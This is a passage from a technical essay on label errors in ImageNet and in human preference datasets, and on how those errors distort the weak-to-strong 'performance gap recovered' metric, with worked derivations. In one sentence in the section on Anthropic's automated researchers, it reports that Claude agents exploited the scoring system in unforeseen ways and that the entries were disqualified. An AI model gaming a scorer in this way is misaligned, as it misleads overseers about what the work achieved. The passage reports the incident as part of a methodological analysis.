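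The corrected labels contain human errors too. After their training, Shankar and colleagues' five labelers reviewed 2,000 images again and changed the labels of 239, mostly because they now knew the classes better. Multi-label scoring can also be lenient. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) follows a procedure that discards problematic images and counts an answer as correct if the reviewers marked it "unclear".

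### Apparent mistakes that turned out to be right

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision model made on the 20,000 ImageNet images relabeled by Shankar and colleagues. The scoring already allowed several labels per image. In 221 cases, the model gave an answer that no reviewer had judged, because no earlier model had given it.

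A panel of five reviewed the new answers and discussed any they disagreed on. In one case, the model answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for images of the city's taxis and found the same car model and license plate design. For 140 of the 221 answers, the panel either accepted the answer or rejected the gold label. It then reviewed all the remaining cases more closely and cleared another 158, including some that the earlier reviewers had marked wrong.

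Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 298 (44%) were correct, unclear, or on images with a bad gold label. The model's multi-label accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. Of the 198 answers from a second model that needed review, the panel found 82 correct and another 10 on images with problematic labels, a total of 46%.

These shares understate how often single-label scoring goes wrong, because the first round of relabeling had already removed many answers from the count of mistakes. The first model's error rate was 10.5% against the original gold labels and 2.1% against the panel's final labels, which suggests that about four in five of its original "mistakes" were defensible or impossible to judge. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers the whole validation set and the second covers only the relabeled part.

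The other 378 mistakes were real. The panel classed about 40% of them as major, meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. One example was "jigsaw puzzle" for pieces of dough. Most of the minor ones were closer calls, like confusing two breeds of large white dog.

Vasudevan and colleagues note that they would have missed any wrong gold label that every model repeated, because they looked only at images on which a model disagreed with the accepted labels. Beyer and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because they kept labels that all the models agreed with. Both methods are therefore most likely to miss the systematic errors that models have learned best.

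### Why published error rates run from 6% to 20%

Volkov and colleagues avoided that problem by reviewing all 50,000 validation images. Seven annotators, trained in-house, worked through related classes together. They drew a box around each object that stood out at first glance and labeled it. They could see model suggestions and discussed hard cases with the researchers throughout.

Their 12% error rate combines two kinds of error. On 4,150 images (8.3%), the gold label is wrong and at least one other class is right. Another 1,886 images (3.8%) show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A further 15,279 images (30.6%) have a correct gold label, but at least one other label is also correct. Counting those as errors too would raise the rate to 43%, while counting only the first kind would lower it to 8%.

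Other published figures differ for similar reasons:

| What the figure counts | Source | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels that crowd workers rejected, among images an algorithm had flagged | *Pervasive Label Errors* | 5.8% |
| Gold label wrong, another class right | Volkov and colleagues | 8.3% |
| Gold label not among the accepted labels | Beyer and colleagues | 10.0% |
| Gold label wrong, including images with no valid class | Volkov and colleagues | 12.1% |
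| More than one correct label | Shankar and colleagues | 18.2% |
| Gold label differs from what workers chose as the main object | Tsipras and colleagues | about 20% |
| More than one correct label | Volkov and colleagues | 33.3% |

The lowest figure is probably too low, since the workers never saw the wrong labels that the algorithm missed. The figures near 20% mostly reflect ambiguity. If a picture shows both a desk and a keyboard, the gold label "desk" is not an error, but a model that answers "keyboard" is still marked wrong. For plain label errors, 8% to 10% seems the best estimate.

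Beyer and colleagues' 10% error rate would rise to about 16% if the 3,163 images they discarded also counted as errors. But crowd workers may have rejected every label on some of those images because they could not identify the animal.

Even the narrow count of wrong labels depends on how each class is defined. Volkov and colleagues preferred to redefine a class to fit its images rather than discard the images. For example, WordNet's class "ear, spike, capitulum" refers to spikes of grain, but nearly all of its images show corn. More labels would be wrong under the original definitions, which may be why Volkov and colleagues' full review found a slightly lower error rate than Beyer and colleagues' partial one.

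Earlier rechecks often contradict one another. Kisel and colleagues compared several and found that 57% of the validation images were covered by more than one recheck. The rechecks gave identical labels for only 33% of the validation set, or a little over half of the images they shared. Even among the images with identical labels, about 6% had a wrong gold label, several valid labels or no clear answer.

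The choice of labels also favors some models over others. Under Volkov and colleagues' labels, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. EVA-02, a top model trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 91%. Part of GPT-5.4's gain comes from accepting any valid label, but EVA-02 was scored the same way. EVA-02 had probably learned from the gold labels which of several valid answers ImageNet uses, as well as some of ImageNet's wrong answers.

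### Datasets built on ImageNet

ImageNetV2, a newer test set with ImageNet's classes, repeated the original collection process as closely as possible, yet even the best models scored about 11 points lower on it. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of this drop to a larger share of images with several valid labels. Shankar and colleagues' results only partly support that explanation. When any correct label was accepted, models still lost 5 to 8 points, while all five human labelers scored within about a point of their ImageNet accuracy. Labels may therefore explain between a quarter and a half of the drop. Vasudevan and colleagues sampled 100 of their model's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 and found that 47 were correct or had a problematic label, about the same share as on ImageNet.

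Volkov and colleagues estimated how many labels are wrong in six of these datasets by looking at images on which two very different models gave the same answer. On ImageNet, these shared answers were wrong 4.7% of the time according to the new labels. On ImageNetV2, they conflicted with the dataset's own labels 11.2% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference to label errors, which implies at least 436 wrong labels among ImageNetV2's 10,000 images. By the same method, the minimum share of wrong labels ranges from 1.5% for ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, toys and other renditions, to 5.8% for ImageNet-A.

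The method assumes that the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the new images than on the old ones. That is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which was built from images that an earlier classifier got wrong, so its true error rate could be well below 5.8%.

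## Human preference labels and methods tuned against them

A gold label that records which of two chatbot responses someone preferred is hard to call right or wrong, because other people may reasonably choose differently. In two of OpenAI's early projects, two labelers given the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. At that rate, even a model that always predicted the majority choice would match a single labeler at most about 84% of the time.

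### What a preference label can be wrong about

Labelers can disagree about which of two responses is better without either choice being a mistake, because some like longer answers than others. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two chatbot responses to someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One discusses factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person.

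Now suppose the question is about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. One response correctly says that it illustrates quantum superposition, and a longer one wrongly says that it illustrates entanglement. A labeler who picks the longer response may be reporting a real preference, but the other response is better. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model also scored the longer response higher, giving it 4.66 and the correct one 4.48.

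Whether a gold label is wrong depends on what the designers want from their labelers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Labelers may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may supply *evidence* about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority* to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

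If labelers extend the designers' judgment, a label is wrong when the designers would have chosen the other response. OpenAI's researchers took this view with InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. They wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they chose labelers partly for agreeing with their own labels. If labels are evidence about quality, a label is wrong when the other response is better, regardless of who prefers it. Coyne puts Anthropic's early work in this category because the company let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. If labelers have the authority to decide which response is better, a label is wrong only when they slip, for example by clicking the wrong button.

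Burns and colleagues do not say which role they have in mind. Their goal is to maximize the reward model's accuracy, which makes the preference itself the target. But they study weak supervision because human raters may one day fail to notice that a response is bad, and that worry only makes sense if a preference is evidence about something else. A student can be right and the labeler wrong only under this evidence view, which suits the physics question much better than the necklace question. Coyne recommends that designers split quality into separate dimensions and decide what the labelers' role is for each one. A label could then be wrong about accuracy but valid about style.

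Some labels may reflect no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite survey research in which people re-interviewed months later answered the same political questions almost at random. They looked for similar inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback on AI. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, so the figure may not carry over to ordinary comparisons of helpfulness. Where labelers have no stable preference, the pair is an ambiguous item, and a student that disagrees with the gold label can't be shown wrong by that label.

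### How often labelers agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people compared summaries of the same text. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time in the training data, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. This suggests that many disagreements came from details somebody had missed, although discussion can also make people conform.

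The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports similar rates of agreement. Labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group whom OpenAI had not screened agreed 77.3% of the time.

For chat data, Zhang and colleagues examined every individual label, including those that dataset makers normally discard. They counted a pair as divergent if labelers preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found such divergence in 39% of pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in Nvidia's HelpSteer2. Factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements they sampled. Errors in a response contributed to 14% of the sampled cases from MultiPref and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. Disagreement about chat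 responses therefore seems to come mostly from ambiguity.

The published versions of such datasets look much more consistent. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) had three to five people rate each response for helpfulness and other qualities, and kept the three ratings that agreed best. It dropped a prompt if even those three differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. The various checks removed about half of all annotations. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Its larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reports 0.89.

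Those figures describe the labels that remained after filtering, so they do not measure how often two people would agree on a new pair. Filtering also leaves in place any bias that all the labelers share, as it did for the moral scenarios in ETHICS.

### The best score a model can expect

Suppose that every pair has a majority view and that each labeler independently matches it with probability *p*. Two labelers agree when both match the majority view or both depart from it:

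agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

With agreement of 73%, the square root is 0.68 and *p* is 0.84. A model that always predicts the majority view would match a single labeler's choice 84% of the time. This is higher than the agreement between two labelers because only the labeler can depart from the majority when compared with the model.

| Who compared responses | Agreement | Score of a perfect majority predictor |
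|---|---|---|
| Researchers, hardest summaries | 65% | 77% |
| Labelers, summaries | 72% | 83% |
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 84% |
| InstructGPT, separate group | 77.3% | 87% |
| Researchers, easiest summaries | 80% | 89% |

The summarization data allow a rough check of this model. With agreement of 72%, the majority choice of three labelers should match the wider majority view about 92% of the time, and should match the choice of a researcher as reliable as a single labeler about 78% of the time. When the researchers pooled three labelers this way, agreement with their own choices rose from 72% to 77%.

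The 84% is an upper limit, because *p* differs from pair to pair. At the other extreme, labelers all agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. Two labelers would still agree 73% of the time, but the best possible predictor would also score only 73%, since it could do no better than chance on the evenly split pairs. Agreement of 73% therefore implies a best score between 73% and 84%. Summaries seem to lie near the top of that range, because pooling labelers helped, which it would not have done in the extreme case. Chat data may lie lower, because Zhang and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to taste.

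*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposes a stricter rule, that agreement between annotators is roughly the limit for a classifier's score. By the arithmetic above, this holds only in the extreme case. Even the higher limit assumes that a model cannot tell which annotator's label it will be scored against. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that, on one set of brain recordings, scored above the usual level of agreement between experts. A single team had labeled the set, and a model can learn one team's judgment.

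### Confidence, length and style

A model can also learn habits that many labelers share. In an experiment reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators preferred more assertive responses, and assertiveness distorted their judgment of errors. Their overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. A student that prefers a hesitant but accurate response could lose points when scored against such labels.

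HelpSteer2 provides weak evidence for researchers' frequent claim that labelers favor long responses. Its helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.08 with response length, compared with 0.94 with correctness. Length could still determine which response labelers prefer when the choice is close. Zhang and colleagues found that it influenced about 40% of the disagreements they examined, but labelers often differed about how much detail they wanted.

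Annotators also pick up habits from their instructions and employers. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators of programming tasks had to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, so a model that judged code only by whether it worked would sometimes disagree with the gold label. The annotators came through two companies, Scale AI and Translated. Those from Scale AI mostly called one response "better", while those from Translated, who handled the non-English prompts, tended to rate the two responses as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the non-English prompts were easier.

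Reward models have strong biases toward longer and better formatted responses. Liu and colleagues paired correct responses with wrong ones that were longer or better formatted, and the best reward models chose the correct response only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This does not prove that the bias came from human labelers, because the training data for some of these models also include preferences from language models.

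### Why Burns and colleagues' reward models recovered so little

Burns and colleagues recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on OpenAI's preference data, and they list the reason as an open question. Noisy labels are one possible explanation. Burns and colleagues don't report how often labelers agreed on these data, but if the rate was close to the 73% among InstructGPT's training labelers, even the best possible predictions would disagree with between 16% and 27% of the test labels.

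Random disagreement of this sort makes PGR less precise, however, but does not lower it on average, because it shrinks the student's gain and the whole gap in the same proportion. With *p* at 0.84, a gap of 15 points measured against the majority view would be about 10 points measured against individual labels.

The training method explains at least part of the low score. Burns and colleagues gave the large model extra training on the conversations and all the candidate responses, without showing which ones people had preferred. PGR rose by 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the point where the model scored best on the gold labels, PGR reached 30% to 40%. The preference labels were the same throughout, so they cannot have been what limited PGR to 10%. Burns and colleagues warn that some of the responses came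 from people or stronger models, which may have made the task artificially easier.

Habits shared by the labelers could still account for some of the gap. Suppose the supervisor scores 62% and the ceiling 72%, and 4 of those 10 points come from the ceiling having learned what OpenAI's labelers tend to like, apart from quality. A student that recovered all of the gap due to quality and none due to habits would get a PGR of 0.6. For habits to explain a PGR of 0.1, they would have to make up nine tenths of the gap, which is hard to believe. A small supervisor can probably also learn a simple habit, such as a liking for confident answers, and pass it on to the student. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the gap comes from habits.

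### Anthropic's automated researchers

Wen and colleagues report the highest PGR on preference data. Their AI agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about eight times as many parameters. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings and code. They worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

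The agents could not see the gold labels directly. They sent a student's predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking at the model's internal workings. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, and the best PGR was a little under three times the human researchers' score.

Wen and colleagues drew their chat data from four datasets, whose gold labels come from quite different places:

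| Dataset | Use | Where the gold labels come from |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Training and testing | About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through Scale AI |
| HelpSteer3 | Training and testing | More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, hired through Scale AI and Translated |
| RM-Bench | Testing only | Right and wrong responses made to order, then checked by people, by running code or against known answers |
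| RewardBench 2 | Testing only | Language-model judges, checking programs, majority votes and manual checks |

The labels in RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 are meant to record which response is right. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write one correct response and one with a planted factual error, and people confirmed that the error was there. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) avoided preference labels because they are subjective. On factual questions, they used a response only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate.

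This mixture makes it less likely that the agents just learned to copy the HelpSteer annotators' preferences. A method that favored long, well-formatted responses would have done badly on the parts of RM-Bench where style is misleading. But the PGR that guided the agents covered all four datasets, so their methods could also adapt to quirks of RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

The results on mathematics and code are better evidence. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and tried them on tasks where the model judges whether a solution is correct, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human researchers' score on code. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. Preferences about tone or length don't affect whether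 a solution is correct, so the best method's success cannot come entirely from fitting such preferences. The agents also exploited the scoring system in ways that Wen and colleagues had not foreseen, and Anthropic says that it detected and disqualified those entries.

The trial at production scale used Claude Sonnet 4 and a different set of preferences about helpfulness. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues call it one of the best and report a PGR of 0.78 for it on the original chat data, so it was probably not the method that reached 0.97.

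The method estimates how likely each of the supervisor's labels is to be wrong, based on the supervisor's confidence and on which response the strong model prefers. The student then trains on the adjusted labels, and the cycle repeats. In the production trial, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not elicit the model's judgment well enough, because they asked only for a one-word choice between the two responses. One trial of one method is not enough to tell whether the method depended on the original data or they applied it poorly.

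### What happens when researchers select on gold labels

Choosing the best of many methods on one test set inflates the winner's score, even if every method is equally good. If 100 methods would each get 75% right in the long run, their scores on a 2,000-item test set would have a standard deviation of about 1 point through luck, and the highest would typically be about 2.4 points above the average. With a gap of 10 points between supervisor and ceiling, that adds 0.24 to the winner's PGR. Real methods tend to get the same items right, so the effect is usually smaller. Scoring the chosen method on a fresh test set removes the inflation.

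A fresh test set does not remove the effect of labelers' habits if the same people label it. Suppose that in 30% of pairs the responses are equally good, and that labelers choose the more confident one 60% of the time. A method that also chooses the more confident response will match the gold label on 60% of those pairs, compared with 50% for choosing at random. It gains 3 points of overall accuracy, or 0.3 of PGR with the same 10-point gap, and it keeps the advantage on any new pairs from those labelers. Researchers who keep whichever method scores highest will tend to keep this one, even if nobody intended to reward confidence.

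OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it, because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labeling process. When picking the best of four summaries, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with their labelers only 46% of the time.

RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, stopped being a good guide to the quality of reward models. The best models came to score above 95% on it, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher scores went with worse results when researchers used the models to train chatbots. In the HelpSteer3 paper, Wang and colleagues point to patterns that gave away the gold labels. In the mathematics items, the preferred answers had one format and the rejected answers another.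 GPT-4 had also chosen some of the gold labels, which favored reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. These patterns did not come from human labelers, but a model can learn human labelers' habits in the same way.

Burns and colleagues' early-stopping results give an idea of how much access to gold labels can raise PGR. Stopping each student when its accuracy on gold labels peaked, rather than training to the end, raised PGR by about 15 points on the text tasks and about 5 points on the preference data. These gains come from a single decision, when to stop, and a team developing a method makes hundreds.

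Most of the 15-point gain is probably real improvement, since students trained for too long start to copy their supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues' confidence term, which reduces this copying, cut the benefit of stopping on gold labels to about 5 points where the supervisor was much weaker than the student. Some of the gain is luck, as they acknowledge, because the highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. Their results do not show whether any of the gain came from matching the annotators' habits.

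The same uncertainty applies to the 0.97. Wen and colleagues showed that agents with unlimited access to a scorer can greatly raise measured PGR, and that their best method also works where the labels record correctness. It is reasonable to infer from how the agents searched that the chat score partly reflects the HelpSteer annotators' habits, but nobody appears to have tested this by rescoring the students with labels from new annotators working under different instructions.

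## How label errors change the performance gap recovered

Label errors unrelated to the models' mistakes leave PGR unchanged on average. If only some of the models have learned the annotators' errors, PGR can be too high or too low, and the distortion is larger when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small.

Nobody appears to have published a formula for this effect. The derivation below is original but builds on a small literature about testing classifiers with noisy labels. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* both found far fewer papers on testing with noisy labels than on training with them.

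### Measured accuracy

Suppose a share *e* of the gold labels in a yes/no test set is wrong, and a model has true accuracy *a*. The model's repeat rate *q* is the share of those wrong labels that its answers match.

On correctly labeled items, true and measured accuracy agree. On mislabeled items they are opposites, because there are only two possible answers. A model that repeats the error is marked right, and a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. The mislabeled items therefore add *e*(1 − *q*) to true accuracy and *eq* to measured accuracy, *A*. Replacing the first amount with the second gives:

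A = a − e(1 − q) + eq = a − e + 2eq

Measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy only if *q*, the share of label errors that the model repeats, is above 50%. With 5% of the labels wrong, a model whose true accuracy is 90% will score 87% if it repeats 20% of the errors and 92% if it repeats 70% of them.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) proved in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that accuracy against human labels is a lower bound on true accuracy if, on the items that people got wrong, the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. With two possible answers, this means the model repeats fewer than half of the human errors.

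They checked the assumption on 200 computer-generated images. The task was to name the most common color or shape, so counting the objects gave the correct answer. The assumption held for all four of their models, although one was right on only 58% of the images that annotators got wrong. These models had trained on generated images, so they probably had little chance to learn the annotators' habits. The ceiling model in a weak-to-strong experiment trains on human labels, so it could more easily violate the assumption.

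### Measured PGR

Let s, w and c stand for student, weak supervisor and ceiling. Putting the three measured accuracies into the definition of PGR cancels the −*e*, which appears in all of them:

measured PGR = [(a_s − a_w) + 2e(q_s − q_w)] / [(a_c − a_w) + 2e(q_c − q_w)]

True PGR is the same fraction without the terms that contain *e*. Label errors therefore change PGR only when the models repeat them at different rates. If all three models repeat 70% of the errors and 5% of the labels are wrong, each measured accuracy is 2 points too high, but these equal shifts cancel and PGR is exactly right.

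The formula treats the three models as fixed. Label errors in the training data may also have made the ceiling model worse at the task, but its true accuracy already includes that effect.

### Why random errors cancel

Suppose the label errors are unrelated to the models' mistakes. A model is then as likely to be right on a mislabeled item as on any other, so it repeats a share 1 − *a* of the errors:

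A = a − e + 2e(1 − a) = (1 − 2e)a + e

Random label errors shrink every accuracy difference between two models by the same factor, 1 − 2*e*, which cancels in PGR because PGR is one difference divided by another. For example, if the weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling have true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, the student recovers 10 of 20 points, a PGR of 0.5. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracies are 66%, 74% and 82%, and the student recovers 8 of 16 points, so PGR is still 0.5.

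*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same shrinkage for the difference between two classifiers. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion for any number of classes. It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on an item's true class and that the true label remains the most common one in each class. Under these assumptions, a perfect classifier scores 1 − *e* in the long run, and no classifier scores higher.

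A score higher than the share of correct labels is a warning sign that the model is matching wrong labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a model scores 97% on a large test set, it must be matching at least two fifths of the wrong labels, because matching every correct label would give it only 95%. If the errors were random, a model could get such a score only by luck on a small test set.

Random errors make PGR less precise. With yes/no labels, the measured difference between two models depends only on the items where they disagree, since exactly one of them is marked correct on each. Label errors don't change the number of these items, so the sampling noise stays about the same while the difference shrinks. At an error rate of *e*, keeping the same precision takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many items. That is 23% more when 5% of the labels are wrong, and more than twice as many when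 16% are wrong, as may be the case for preference labels from a single labeler.

*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) works out a similar exchange rate between noisy and perfect labels for measuring one classifier's accuracy. It finds that surprisingly few noisy items can be enough to replace one perfectly labeled item.

Sampling noise affects PGR more than accuracy because PGR divides the noise by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one student had an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The ceiling was 0.898, which implies a gap of about 0.21. Dividing 0.009 by 0.21 gives about 0.042, so the stated spread in PGR seems to reflect only the student's variation. Including uncertainty about the supervisor and the ceiling would make it wider.

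For the same reason, a guarantee from Chen and colleagues is less useful for PGR. They show that, with 1,000 noisy items, there is at least a 99% chance that a model's measured accuracy is no more than 4.8 points above its long-run value. They call this bound very tight, and it may be good enough for choosing among models that differ widely. With a gap of 10 points, however, an error of 4.8 points in student accuracy changes PGR by 0.48. The usual error is much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points for a model that scores 85%, but even that changes PGR by 0.11.

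### An example in which the ceiling has learned the errors

Now suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that the ceiling has learned many of the annotators' systematic errors. The figures in the first two columns are made up for illustration:

| Model | Accuracy on correctly labeled items | Repeat rate | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 70% | 0.4 | 69.5% | 68.5% |
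| Student | 90% | 0.2 | 89.5% | 86.5% |
| Ceiling | 92% | 0.7 | 88.9% | 90.9% |

The student gets 90% of the correctly labeled items right, which is 85.5% of the whole test set. It also gives the true answer on four fifths of the mislabeled items, which adds 4 points, for a true accuracy of 89.5%. When it is scored against the gold labels, the student gets credit on a mislabeled item only if it repeats the error. It does so on one fifth of them, which adds 1 point to the 85.5%, for a measured accuracy of 86.5%.

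In true accuracy, the student is 20.0 points above the supervisor and the ceiling is 19.4 points above it, so true PGR is 1.03. Measured PGR is 18.0/22.4, or 0.80. A reader would conclude from the measured PGR that a fifth of the gap remains, when the student is slightly more accurate than the ceiling.

If only the student's repeat rate changes, from 0.2 to 0.7, its true accuracy falls to 87.0% and its measured accuracy rises to 89.0%. True PGR is now 0.90 and measured PGR is 0.92. The student is worse at the task than before, but its measured PGR is 0.12 higher. In this example, measured PGR is too low until the student repeats about 67% of the label errors, and slightly too high after that.

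More test items would not fix the first result, because measured PGR would converge to 0.80. Dorner and Hardt show that label errors can reverse the order of two classifiers in this way if the worse one fits the errors better, for instance because it trained on part of the test set. The ceiling model here did not train on the test items, but it learned from labels with the same errors.

Their main theorem is that, with a large enough labeling budget, collecting one label for each of many items identifies the better of two classifiers more reliably than collecting several labels for each of fewer items. The theorem allows for some dependence between the labels and the classifiers, but it can fail when labeling errors favor the worse classifier. In that case, taking a majority vote on each item may help if most annotators get the item right.

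The usual statistical correction doesn't help either. If the error rate is known and the errors are random, the formula for random errors can be run backward:

a = (A − e) / (1 − 2e)

Su describes earlier work by Lam and Stork and by Carlotto (2009) that estimates true accuracy from a known or assumed error rate. Applied to the ceiling in the table, this formula changes the measured accuracy from 90.9% to 95.4%, which is further from the true 88.9%. It also leaves PGR at 0.80, because it multiplies every difference in accuracy by the same factor. Researchers can't correct PGR from the overall error rate alone, because they need to know how often each model repeats the label errors.

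### When PGR is too high

Subtracting true PGR from measured PGR gives:

measured PGR − true PGR = 2e × [q_s − (PGR × q_c + (1 − PGR) × q_w)] / measured gap

PGR on the right-hand side is the true PGR, and the measured gap is the ceiling's measured accuracy minus the supervisor's. The expression in round brackets is a weighted average of the ceiling's and the supervisor's repeat rates. If both the true and measured gaps are positive, the measured PGR is too high when the student's repeat rate is above this average and too low when it is below.

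If the ceiling repeats more label errors than the supervisor does, the condition for overstatement can also be written as:

(q_s − q_w) / (q_c − q_w) > true PGR

The left-hand side is the share of the difference in repeat rates that the student covered, and the right-hand side is the share of the accuracy gap that it recovered. With a student repeat rate of 0.7, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 0.90, so measured PGR is a little too high. With a repeat rate of 0.2, the left-hand side is −0.67, far below the right-hand side of 1.03, so measured PGR is too low. When errors are random, the two sides are equal, which also shows why those errors cancel.

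If the ceiling repeats fewer errors than the supervisor, the inequality reverses. If both repeat the same share, PGR is too high whenever the student repeats a larger share.

The condition implies that the measured PGR can be too high even when every model's measured accuracy is too low. Suppose the repeat rates are 0.1 for the supervisor, 0.4 for the student and 0.2 for the ceiling. All three are below one half, so by Xu and colleagues' result every measured accuracy is a lower bound. But the student's repeat rate is the highest, so the measured PGR is too high for any true PGR between 0 and 1.

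Comparing two training methods is simpler because they usually share a supervisor and a ceiling, so the performance gap recovered has the same denominator for both. The method with the higher measured accuracy therefore gets the higher score. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a method whose student is truly 1 point less accurate still scores higher if that student's repeat rate is more than 0.1 above the other's.

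### Why small gaps are fragile

Repeat rates lie between 0 and 1, so *q_s* − *q_w* and *q_c* − *q_w* lie between −1 and 1. Label errors can therefore shift the numerator and denominator of PGR by at most 2*e* each, or up to 10 points if 5% of the labels are wrong. A shift of a few points hardly matters when the gap is 40 points, but it can largely determine the result when the gap is 5.

The two shifts are linked, because both depend on the supervisor's repeat rate. If true PGR is between 0 and 1, the weighted average in the formula above also lies between 0 and 1, and so PGR can be wrong by at most 2*e* divided by the measured gap:

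| Wrong labels | Gap of 30 points | Gap of 20 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

These are worst cases, reached only if the student repeats every label error and the models it is compared with repeat none, or the other way round. If the student's repeat rate differs from the weighted average by 0.3, the distortion is three tenths of the figure in the table. With 2% of the labels wrong and a gap of 20 points, the distortion is 0.06, which is probably less than the uncertainty from other sources in many experiments. With 5% wrong and a gap of 10 points, it is 0.30.

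Lang and colleagues used a better supervisor, which cut the gap on SciQ from 28.7 to 9.6 points. If 2% of SciQ's labels were wrong, this smaller gap would raise the largest possible distortion in the performance gap recovered from 0.14 to 0.42.

In Lang and colleagues' experiments, the student with a negative PGR on BoolQ scored 2.69 points below its supervisor. If 4.5% of the test labels are wrong, as in Clark and colleagues' sample, a repeat rate 0.30 lower than the supervisor's would account for the whole gap. That is a large difference, but smaller than the one between the student and the ceiling in the example above, so the negative result is probably real but not certain.

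If the true gap is smaller than 2*e*, label errors could in principle close or reverse the measured gap. Closing it would leave PGR undefined, and reversing it would give a better student a lower PGR. Even without label errors, small gaps can produce extreme PGRs. EleutherAI left some extremely low PGRs out of one of its graphs, from experiments with simple classifiers built on the strong model's activations, but doesn't say whether small gaps caused them.

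The effect of label errors also depends on how researchers combine results. Burns and colleagues report the median PGR across the text datasets, so a few datasets with tiny gaps cannot dominate the result. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* averages the PGRs computed against each supervisor when a student learns from several, so one supervisor close to the ceiling can shift the average a lot. Neither method removes a distortion that has the same direction in every PGR, which could happen if ceiling models usually learn more of the annotators' errors than students do.

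### More than two classes

With more than two classes, a model can also respond to a mislabeled item with a third answer that matches neither the gold label nor the true one. Such an answer is wrong under both kinds of scoring, so it doesn't separate measured from true accuracy. Let *r* be the share of label errors on which the model gives the true label. Then:

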